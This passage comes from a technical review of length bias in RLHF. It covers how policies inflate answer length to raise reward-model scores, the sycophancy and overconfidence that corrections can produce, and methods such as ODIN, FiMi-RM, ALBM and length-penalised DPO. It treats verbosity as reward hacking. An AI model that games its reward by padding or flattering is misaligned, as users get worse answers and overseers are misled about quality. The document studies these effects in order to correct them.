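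Stopping training well before the policy reaches the optimum, as developers usually do, can weaken the amplification. So can the variety of possible answers to real prompts, because a few excellent short answers can outweigh a general advantage for long ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses such a case for answers that flatter the user. To adapt it to length, suppose every long answer scores 1, while 99% of short answers score 0 and 1% score 2. With $\beta = 1$ the policy shifts towards long answers, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the rare high-scoring short answers outweigh the long ones by about 220 to 1. Strong optimisation can therefore favour brevity if the reward model gives its highest scores to short answers.

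### Verbosity as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums, ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both the good and the bad replies, following different instructions for each.

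To separate the effect of length from other effects, they sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each band. A reward increase within a band can't come from length, except through the small length differences that remain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after RLHF (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
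| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from longer answers. Stack was partly an exception because its answers were already near the length cap before RLHF. One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before RLHF, the model answered with a single sentence about muscle memory. After RLHF, it gave a paragraph that added discomfort, the danger of falling, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

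For the last row of the table, the team threw out the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This formula scores only length, yet the policies trained with it did about as well as those trained on human preferences. OpenAI models judged the comparisons in place of human raters, and they may have a length bias themselves. But length can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48%. Removing the KL penalty made the policy's answers longer but lowered its win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by describing more.

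Their countermeasures had mixed results. Four changed the last stage of training. On WebGPT, tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards or leaving out long answers cut the mean answer length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, with win rates of 45% to 49% against ordinary RLHF. Training with a length penalty succeeded only on RLCD, and training without long answers succeeded only on WebGPT. In the other cases the reward stopped rising, as one would expect if the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting model.

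Changing the preference data worked better, but only on some datasets. The team balanced each dataset by dropping pairs until the chosen answer was shorter as often as it was longer. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before RLHF, and beat the policy trained with ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model agreed with raters only 52.6% of the time, which is close to chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation between length and reward. Another method added pairs in which an answer to the question asked is preferred to an answer to a different question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without lowering accuracy, but it made answers on RLCD longer than ordinary RLHF did.

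Whether RLHF makes answers longer depends on what the reward model has learned to reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers, it scored longer answers slightly lower, and RLHF with it didn't lengthen the output. This may be because refusals are short and usually harmless.

The same problem appeared later in a larger model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. The model's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A modified training method achieved comparable or larger gains in quality with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require doubling the length.

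### Five newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four are recent and score near the top of RewardBench2, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer. Three of these are from the Skywork family and one is from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth dates from 2023 and is built on the smaller DeBERTa network.

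The team used grade-school maths problems because a solution can be longer or shorter and still be correct. For each problem, a Llama model produced an incorrect solution, a correct one of similar length and a wordy rewrite of the correct one. These solutions averaged 184, 171 and 477 words, respectively. The team measured how often the reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. A model with no length bias would do equally well with the short and wordy versions.

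| Reward model | Short correct solution beats incorrect | Wordy correct solution beats incorrect | Wordy, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the usual bias towards longer answers. It couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, and did well only when the correct answer was much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Padding the correct solution lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute's model by 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

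Their correction edits the reward model's internal activity and needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the vector $h$. The team averaged this vector over wordy correct solutions and over short correct ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length one. The result, $p$, is the direction in which the representation moves as solutions get wordier. They then removed that component from every answer's vector before the model computed the score:

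$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The last column of the table shows the effect of the correction, which closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but did little for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa's accuracy on wordy solutions fell to about chance because it had relied on length alone. For most of the models, a simple classifier could tell wordy from short solutions almost perfectly before the researchers removed one such direction, but did little better than guessing afterwards. More of the signal remained in the smallest Skywork model.

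The correction did little harm elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, within the 5-point margin the team had set as acceptable. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. For open-ended prompts, the team computed a new length direction from similar prompts. The correction then improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models and lowered it for the Allen Institute's.

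The same method reduced a bias against answers that express doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong one fell by 22.6 points on average, and the correction removed nearly all of that penalty. This matters for brevity because a policy trained on a reward model with this bias learns to drop the few words that express real doubt. The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. On questions the reward models could answer correctly, they still favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, and removing one direction also reduced agreement with users who were right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which shares several researchers with this study, argues that correcting one bias can redirect the policy towards another.

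### Error or fair judgement?

Raters may sometimes be right to prefer a longer answer, because it often contains more. Hu and colleagues take this view of automatic judges. Singhal and colleagues also accept that rewarding length may be legitimate. Answers from their starting models averaged as few as 59 tokens, and some were probably too short.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) argue in *RATE* that much of the reported bias in reward models comes from poor measurement. Researchers often compare the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset, but the long ones may also be more helpful or better written. Asking a language model to change only an answer's length doesn't solve the problem, because the model tends to improve other things too. In one of their examples, a film review full of typing errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel,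 but also fixed the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone who compared only the two scores would attribute the two-point rise to the opening letter.

Their solution is to have the language model change the feature and then change it back, and to compare the two rewrites. Both reviews now have clean spelling and score −5.6, so the effect of the opening letter is zero. When Reber and colleagues applied this to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in the naive comparison, and they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact. They also found that one reward model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed and may have started to penalise complexity.

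Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the same double rewriting and still found a bias. They made pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as wordiness, jargon or vagueness, and reward models and automatic judges chose the wordy version 60.1% of the time. Three people also judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over five features, the correlation with the feature was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for the reward models' choices, so the models favoured what people mildly disliked. The rewriting wasn't perfect, since the wordy version in their sample pair about exercise also contains slightly more information: it specifies 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol.

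The two results are compatible because Reber and colleagues measured the average size of the effect on the score, while Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the longer version won. A small advantage that appears in most pairs would produce both findings. It could also make answers much longer, since the toy model above doubled its length with a reward of only 0.04 per paragraph.

Telling whether a preference for longer answers is an error or a fair judgement requires tests in which the longer answer isn't always the better one. Soumik's padded and cut-off pairs, taken together, provide such a test for automatic judges. In Fein and colleagues' maths test, which sets length against correctness, a preference for length or brevity is clearly an error if it changes which answer wins.

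*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with separate ratings of accuracy and potential harm. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the ratings relevant to safety. Raters who generally reward thoroughness can therefore choose the more dangerous answer.

A fair preference for completeness should also depend on the question. Borisov and colleagues cite evidence that people like simple explanations for simple events and want more only when the subject requires it. A reward model that had learned this would reward length on some prompts but not others. The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested do this to some extent. They penalised wordy maths solutions, but on the wider range of prompts in RewardBench2 their scores still rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Some of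 that correlation is probably bias and some reflects answers that were longer because they were better, so a correction that forced it to zero would remove the legitimate part along with the bias.

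## Taking length out of the reward

### A fixed price per token

The simplest correction for a reward model that overrates long answers is to charge for every token. If $r$ is the learned reward, $\ell$ the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ the price, the policy trains on

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell(y)$$

The price is the same for every question, which is where the method fails. Take two of the earlier examples with invented scores and a price of 0.01 per token:

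| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: the year alone | 10 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Bridge: the year and a history | 110 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Puncture: omits finding the glass | 80 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Puncture: complete | 300 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty corrects the ranking on the bridge question but reverses a correct ranking on the puncture question. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the reward gap of 0.7 would multiply the starting model's odds of giving the incomplete repair rather than the complete one by about 1,100.

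A lower length penalty can work for both questions. The bridge question requires a penalty above 0.005 points per token, and the puncture question requires one below about 0.0068. But suppose a third question, on pension options, has a 900-token answer that scores 2 points more than a 300-token answer that omits the tax rules. The longer answer gets the higher reward only if the penalty is below 0.0033, so no single penalty works for all three questions.

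Singhal and colleagues used a version that adds $\left(1-\frac{\ell}{N}\right)s$ to the reward, where $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens, $N$ is a maximum length and $s$ is a running estimate of how much rewards vary. This bonus is almost $s$ for a very short answer and falls by $s/N$ with each token, reaching zero at length $N$. On RLCD, the one dataset where training succeeded, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF only 44% of the time.

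A fixed length penalty can also cause harm that doesn't show up in measurements of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. One plausible reason is that expressing doubt takes words, which the penalty discourages.

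### ODIN: two scores, one thrown away

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, moved the correction into the reward model. A reward model normally ends in a single layer, called a head, that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a score. ODIN has two heads on the same representation, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). The training data are ordinary preference pairs, with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and the two scores together have to predict the raters' choice:

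$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \text{logistic}\big(r^Q(y_w)+r^L(y_w)-r^Q(y_l)-r^L(y_l)\big)$$

A second term separates their roles. With $\rho$ for the correlation across a training batch,

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell)$$

This is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score rises in perfect step with it. A third term, $\mathcal{L}_O = |W_Q W_L^\top|$, pushes the weights of the two heads, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards being at right angles, so that they read different parts of the representation. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy both extra terms, so Chen and colleagues normalised the weights to rule that out. The full loss is

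$$\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}_L(y_w)+\mathcal{L}_L(y_l)\big] + \lambda_O\mathcal{L}_O$$

with both $\lambda$s set to 1. After this training the length head has done its job of soaking up the raters' taste for length. Reinforcement learning uses the quality score alone.

The team trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

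ODIN reduced the preference for longer answers less than that near-zero correlation suggests. When raters had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% with the ordinary reward model to 45.4% with ODIN, still worse than guessing. When they had preferred the longer one, it fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the ordinary reward model chose it in about 78% and ODIN in about 73%, so more than half of the excess over the raters' rate remained.

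This may be because the correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas preference training determines only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore reach a pooled correlation of zero by giving lower scores to all answers to prompts that tend to get long ones, while still scoring the longer answer in each pair higher.

Chen and colleagues ran many training configurations and compared the best policies at matched lengths between 230 and 260 tokens, rather than reporting a single change in length. The starting model averaged 220 tokens. Eight college students rated answers to 60 prompts in each comparison and favoured ODIN over training with a length penalty at every length, most clearly at 260 tokens. Matching lengths makes this a cleaner test than a raw win rate, although the students had instructions to value brevity. Scores on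 general benchmarks barely changed, apart from a rise from 32.7 to 34.6 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

### Counterfactual pairs

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) changed the reward model's training data but not its design. They created pairs in which only the length or only the content varies.

They began with 50,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a collection of 699,000 preference pairs, choosing only pairs in which the longer answer had won. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the answers in two ways:

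- **Same content, different length.** The rewrite adds or removes filler, repetition and formatting until the answer is about as long as its rival. Two answers count as equally long if they fall in the same one of five bands, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens.
- **Same length, different content.** The rewrite drops a detail or swaps a fact. In one example, a reply that calls an album the singer's fourth becomes one that calls it the fifth.

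The first kind shows which preferences depend on length. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer $A$ to a short answer $B$. Let $A'$ be $A$ rewritten to $B$'s length. If the model now prefers $B$ to $A'$, its preference has flipped even though $A'$ supposedly has the same content as $A$. Kim and colleagues made several rewrites for each pair and called the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flipped. By this test, 47.4% of the pairs were biased.

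The flipped comparisons became training pairs, with $B$ marked as better than $A'$. The second kind of rewrite produced pairs with the original $A$ marked as better than an equally long but altered $A''$. Together they made 412,286 new pairs, which were used to fine-tune a reward model.

The labels are the weak point. $A$ beat $B$ in the source data, but the method marks $B$ above $A'$ because the reward model's ranking reversed. That label is wrong if $A$ won on content that the model failed to detect in shorter form. Some of the altered answers also aren't clearly worse. One permitted edit, elaboration, added the names of two hit songs to the reply about the singer. The filter for faulty rewrites removed fewer than 1% of them. It was a classifier trained on the same rewrites, each labelled by the instruction that had produced it, so it was a poor check on whether GPT-4o-mini had followed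 the instruction.

The base model was OpenLLaMA-3B. Its reward models were tested on Chatbot Arena votes and the original RewardBench, where each item is a choice between two answers and random guessing would score 50%. On real Arena votes in which a much shorter answer had won, the original reward model matched the voters' choice 24.9% of the time, and the two fully retrained ones did so 49.3% and 50.8% of the time. On RewardBench, one retrained model averaged 50.6% and the other 48.6%, the same as the original model. The training removed a strong preference for length, but the retrained models still could not reliably pick the better answer.

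The policies trained on these rewards nevertheless improved. Their answers became almost half as long. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to between 36% and 37%, and the raw win rate rose from 28.5% to between 31% and 33%. Most of the gain depends on the length adjustment, which can favor short answers. In an extended version of the paper, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 8B, and the length-controlled win rate was about 6%, compared with 2% for the original reward model. The methods ranked in the same order, but the policy was weak by the standards of the time.

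### FiMi-RM: fitting the curve first

A fixed price assumes that every extra token adds the same amount of undeserved reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured the relation before removing it. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model $r$ on preference pairs, leaving its length bias in place.
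2. Train a tiny second network $f$, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. It maximises $|\rho(r, f(\ell))|$ while the reward model stays fixed.
3. Train the reward model to predict raters' choices while minimising the same correlation, so that $f$ can no longer predict its scores. Every eight steps, switch to updating $f$, which looks for whatever relation with length remains.

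Only the reward model is then used to score answers. Updating the tiny network is quick, so the whole procedure took about 25% less time than ordinary training for the same number of steps.

The fitted reward curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. Suppose the bias adds one point over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards. A penalty of 0.01 points per token exactly cancels the bias for a 100-token answer, but it takes four points from a 400-token answer, leaving it three points below what its quality deserves. The overcorrection is largest for the long answers that a fixed penalty already puts at risk.

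Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B as reward models on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues. On Qwen, overall accuracy was 70.1% for the ordinary reward model and 69.8% for FiMi-RM. FiMi-RM was less accurate where raters preferred the longer answer (73.6%, down from 80.7%) and more accurate where they preferred the shorter (65.7%, up from 56.9%). Raters chose the longer answer 58% of the time. By the same arithmetic as for ODIN, the ordinary reward model did so about 65% of the time, ODIN 63% and FiMi-RM 57%. On Gemma the figures were about 69%, 63% and 54%, so FiMi-RM chose the longer answer somewhat less often than the raters did.

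The team then used each reward model to label pairs for DPO. The win rates below are length-controlled, with the fine-tuned starting model as the opponent and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Reward model | Qwen: mean tokens | Qwen: win rate | Gemma: mean tokens | Gemma: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 58.6% | 267 | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 227 | 57.7% | 250 | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 244 | 58.9% | 214 | 58.0% |
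| FiMi-RM | 174 | 62.2% | 189 | 59.5% |

The advantage also appeared when the reward model picked the best of eight answers. It was largest with GRPO on Qwen, where the mean length fell from 1,285 to 999 characters and the win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4%.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the best-of-eight test on Qwen with a straight line in place of the network's curve. The win rate was 71.7%, compared with 72.6% for the full method and 68.3% for the ordinary reward model. On 805 instructions, a difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance. A polynomial did worse than no correction, with a win rate of 67.1% and longer answers. The straight-line result has a simple explanation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale or starting point, so making the reward uncorrelated with a line in $\ell$ is the same as making it uncorrelated with $\ell$, which is the condition ODIN imposes on its quality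 head. The finding that the bias is curved matters for anyone setting a penalty per token, but there is little evidence that a correction needs to include the curve.

FiMi-RM also removes any reward that longer answers deserve, because the network $f$ takes only their length as input. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero, since people sometimes explicitly ask for detail.

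### ALBM: putting some of the length back

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, had already tried to answer that question. Their method, ALBM, separates length from quality much as ODIN does, with the same correlation and right-angle terms. It also trains each head to predict the raters' choices by itself. Instead of discarding the length score $l$, it adds a third head that reads only the prompt and outputs a weight $p(x)$:

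$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,l(x,y)$$

If the length head gives the fuller of two answers one extra point, a weight of 0.1 on the bridge question adds 0.1 to that answer's reward, while a weight of 0.8 on the puncture adds 0.8. All three heads learn from the same preference pairs, so nobody has to label prompts by how long their answers should be.

On WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ODIN and with Singhal and colleagues' method of balancing the data by length. The last column compares each policy with the one trained on the ordinary reward model, with GPT-4o as the judge:

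| Reward model | Accuracy | Mean answer length (tokens) | Policy's wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 |

The fine-tuned starting model averaged 198 tokens, so ALBM removed about half the length that ordinary RLHF had added, and its policy won more often than it lost. The policy trained on balanced data gave answers much shorter than the starting model's and lost badly.

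Bu and colleagues also split the data into "length-sensitive" queries, where the rater had chosen the longer of two answers, and "length-neutral" ones. On the neutral queries, ALBM and ODIN had the same margin of wins over losses, eight points. ALBM's whole advantage came from the sensitive queries, where it was ten points ahead of the ordinary policy and ODIN was 14 behind. Because the labels depend on the rater's choice, a question about a date would count as length-sensitive if the shorter answer had the date wrong. The split shows that ALBM does better where longer answers won, but it isn't direct evidence that some questions need longer answers.

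A separate test on Reddit questions is more persuasive. The team lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much this changed each reward model's accuracy. Across forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, ALBM's sensitivity to length followed the variation in human ratings more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary reward model's did.

The gain in accuracy was less consistent across base models. With Llama 3 8B, ALBM scored 63.3%, below the ordinary reward model's 64.5%, and with Vicuna-13B the two scored nearly the same. ALBM beat the other corrections with both models, so its more dependable benefit is losing less accuracy than they do.

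Another limit of ALBM is that its length score keeps rising with length, even after the person has what they need. A positive weight only sets how steeply the score rises, so on a prompt with a high weight, the 600th token adds to the reward just as the 60th does. Any limit on length has to come from the quality score and the KL penalty.

### Which results can be compared

The headline figures come from different contests:

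| Method | Base model and data | Change in length from ordinary reward | Quality result | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Vicuna-7B, OpenAssistant | None reported; lengths matched | Preferred at every length | Policy trained with a length penalty |
| Counterfactual pairs | OpenLLaMA-3B, RLHFlow | Down by almost half | 19% → 36–37%, length-controlled | Llama 2 7B Chat |
| FiMi-RM with DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, Anthropic dialogues | 254 → 174 tokens | 58.6% → 62.2%, length-controlled | Fine-tuned starting model |
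| ALBM | Vicuna-7B, WebGPT | 261 → 228 tokens | 37% wins, 28% losses | Policy trained on ordinary reward |

FiMi-RM's 62% win rate and the counterfactual method's 37% don't show which method is better, because one was measured against the method's own starting model and the other against Llama 2. ALBM's win rate isn't controlled for length, so GPT-4o may have rated its answers higher partly because they were longer than ODIN's.

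Comparisons within a single paper are safer. Zhao and colleagues test the length penalty, ODIN and FiMi-RM with the same models, data and judge, and Bu and colleagues do the same for balancing, ODIN and ALBM. Kim and colleagues also report a win rate for ODIN, 12.2%, but they trained that policy with different software and settings, so the gap may not come from the reward model. None of the three later papers tests the methods proposed in the other two, but all three test ODIN. It did slightly better than ordinary training in Zhao and colleagues' experiments and worse in the other two. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's.

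*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that overcorrected or shifted the policy onto another bias, even if the scorer knew the true quality of every answer. Better-matched experiments wouldn't solve this problem. The damage appears only in the answers the policy writes after training. The paper recommends optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 published works it examined on correcting such biases reported enough to establish that the correction had worked. The experiments above did train policies, but their main results cover length, win rates and some general benchmarks, so a policy whose answers had become shorter and more overconfident, like the one trained with a fixed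 penalty on length, could have passed these tests.

### Remove length, or learn what each prompt deserves?

ODIN and FiMi-RM are meant to produce a reward that doesn't depend on length at all. Padding then doesn't raise the reward, and nobody has to decide how long an answer should be. But if the reward model had been using length as a rough sign of completeness, removing length's influence makes the reward less reliable on questions that need a long answer. A reward model that could detect the missing step in the puncture repair wouldn't need that sign, but accuracies of 58% to 70% suggest that these models often miss such omissions.

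Zero correlation between score and length is also a doubtful target when the starting point is unknown. The correction by Fein and colleagues raised that correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 in a reward model that its developers had overcorrected.

ALBM is designed to learn how long the answer to each prompt should be, which is closer to what a user wants. But it learns this from the same raters whose bias made the correction necessary. If they overrate long answers to a particular kind of question, the prompt head will learn that such questions need long answers. Preference pairs alone can't show whether the questions do need them or the raters just habitually favor them.

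Settling this would take information from outside the pairs, such as a checklist of required content like the one for the puncture, or readers' reports of where they had read enough.

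## How training algorithms lengthen answers, and penalties that shorten them

Training can lengthen answers even without a reward model. DPO doesn't use one, and in mathematics GRPO can take its reward from a program that checks the final answer. In both methods, the formula used to update the model can favour longer answers. For reasoning models, a reward based only on correct answers also doesn't penalise unnecessary reasoning.

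### How DPO favours length

DPO takes the formula for the optimal RLHF policy and solves it for the reward. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt, the result is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The sum appears because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers call $\hat r$ the implicit reward. Training widens the gap between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ by lowering the loss

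$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \text{logistic}\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

*SteadyThought* (2026) points out that adding up contributions from every token makes the training signal depend on length. Suppose each token of an answer has become 5% more likely than it was in the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, each token adds about 0.005 to the implicit reward, so a 100-token answer scores 0.49 and a 400-token answer scores 1.95. Training can therefore widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers by making each token of a long preferred answer slightly more likely, or each token of a long rejected answer slightly less likely. The effect depends on which answers in the data are longer.

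DPO can make a model's answers much longer even when the preferred answers in the training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues, where preferred answers were about 5% longer than rejected ones, and on Reddit summaries, where they were about 8% longer. After DPO, the model's answers were on average twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from its starting point, gave longer answers.

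Park and colleagues then measured how the implicit reward varied with length. The two had little or no correlation on the answers in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. The policy had moved to lengths that the data didn't cover, where raters' choices had not corrected the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists this as a structural weakness of DPO-like methods. A developer who checks only held-out preference pairs can therefore miss the problem.

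### Subtracting length or dividing by it

Park and colleagues' remedy was to put a price of $\alpha$ per token into the RLHF objective and derive DPO again. The new loss is

$$-\log \text{logistic}\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

The added term is positive when the winner is longer. It then accounts for part of the rater's choice, which leaves less for the policy to learn. Each pair's update is scaled by a weight, which is the logistic function of the negated expression in brackets. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73.

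The policies trained with the length penalty stayed much closer to the starting model's answer length. At the same $\beta$, their win rates with GPT-4 as the judge didn't differ significantly from ordinary DPO's, which is a good result because GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. Park and colleagues also compared runs that produced answers of equal average length. A low $\beta$ with a length penalty beat a high $\beta$ without one by nearly 20% on the dialogues and nearly 15% on the summaries. Penalizing length evidently left the policy more room to improve in other ways than a high $\beta$ did, since a high $\beta$ restrains every change from the starting model.

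Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divided by length instead. They also dropped the reference model, so the reward is the average log probability of the answer's tokens:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The loss has the same form as DPO's, except that the winner's reward has to exceed the loser's by a set margin. Because the reward is divided by the answer's length, doubling the length with equally likely tokens leaves it unchanged. Without the division, every extra token would lower the total log probability, so a long winner would start with a much lower reward than a short loser, and training would have to inflate the probability of long text to compensate. When Meng and colleagues removed the division in a test on Mistral 7B, the model produced long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

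They also correlated the average log probability with answer length on held-out data. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's correlation is between the other two because DPO uses the ratio of the model's probability for an answer to a reference model's. Both probabilities are low for long answers, so the ratio cancels much of the effect of length.

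Despite the lower correlation, Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B wrote 3% less after DPO and 4% less after SimPO, while Gemma 2 9B wrote 17% more after SimPO. DPO therefore doesn't always lengthen answers, and dividing by length removes one incentive to write more but doesn't ensure that answers are the right length.

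### Later tests on real raters

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, retested the subtraction method on MultiPref, a set of 30,847 judgments by 227 identified raters. They also tested SamPO, a 2024 method that samples tokens from the longer answer so that the extra length no longer produces a larger update (*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2025).

Their most useful measure doesn't depend on a judge. It compares how well the implicit reward predicts raters' choices on held-out pairs where one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other with how well it does on held-out pairs of more similar length. A positive gap means that the policy has learned the raters' preference for longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues interpret a negative gap as a preference for the shorter answer.

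| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B: mean tokens | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B: mean tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| DPO with length price | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

With a coefficient of 0.005, the length penalty removed 77% and 89% of the added tokens but overshot. At the published value of 0.02, answers shrank to 138 tokens and Markdown became more common than under DPO, as the training pressure shifted from length to formatting. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's.

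BA-DPO, their own method, also adds a term to the brackets but learns its size from the data. The term is a single number, $\theta$, that favours the longer answer whenever the lengths differ by the factor of 1.5. The learned value was between 0.69 and 0.81, so length alone roughly doubled the longer answer's odds of winning. The policy then learned less from pairs in which length had helped the winner. This removed about half of DPO's lengthening and nearly closed the gap.

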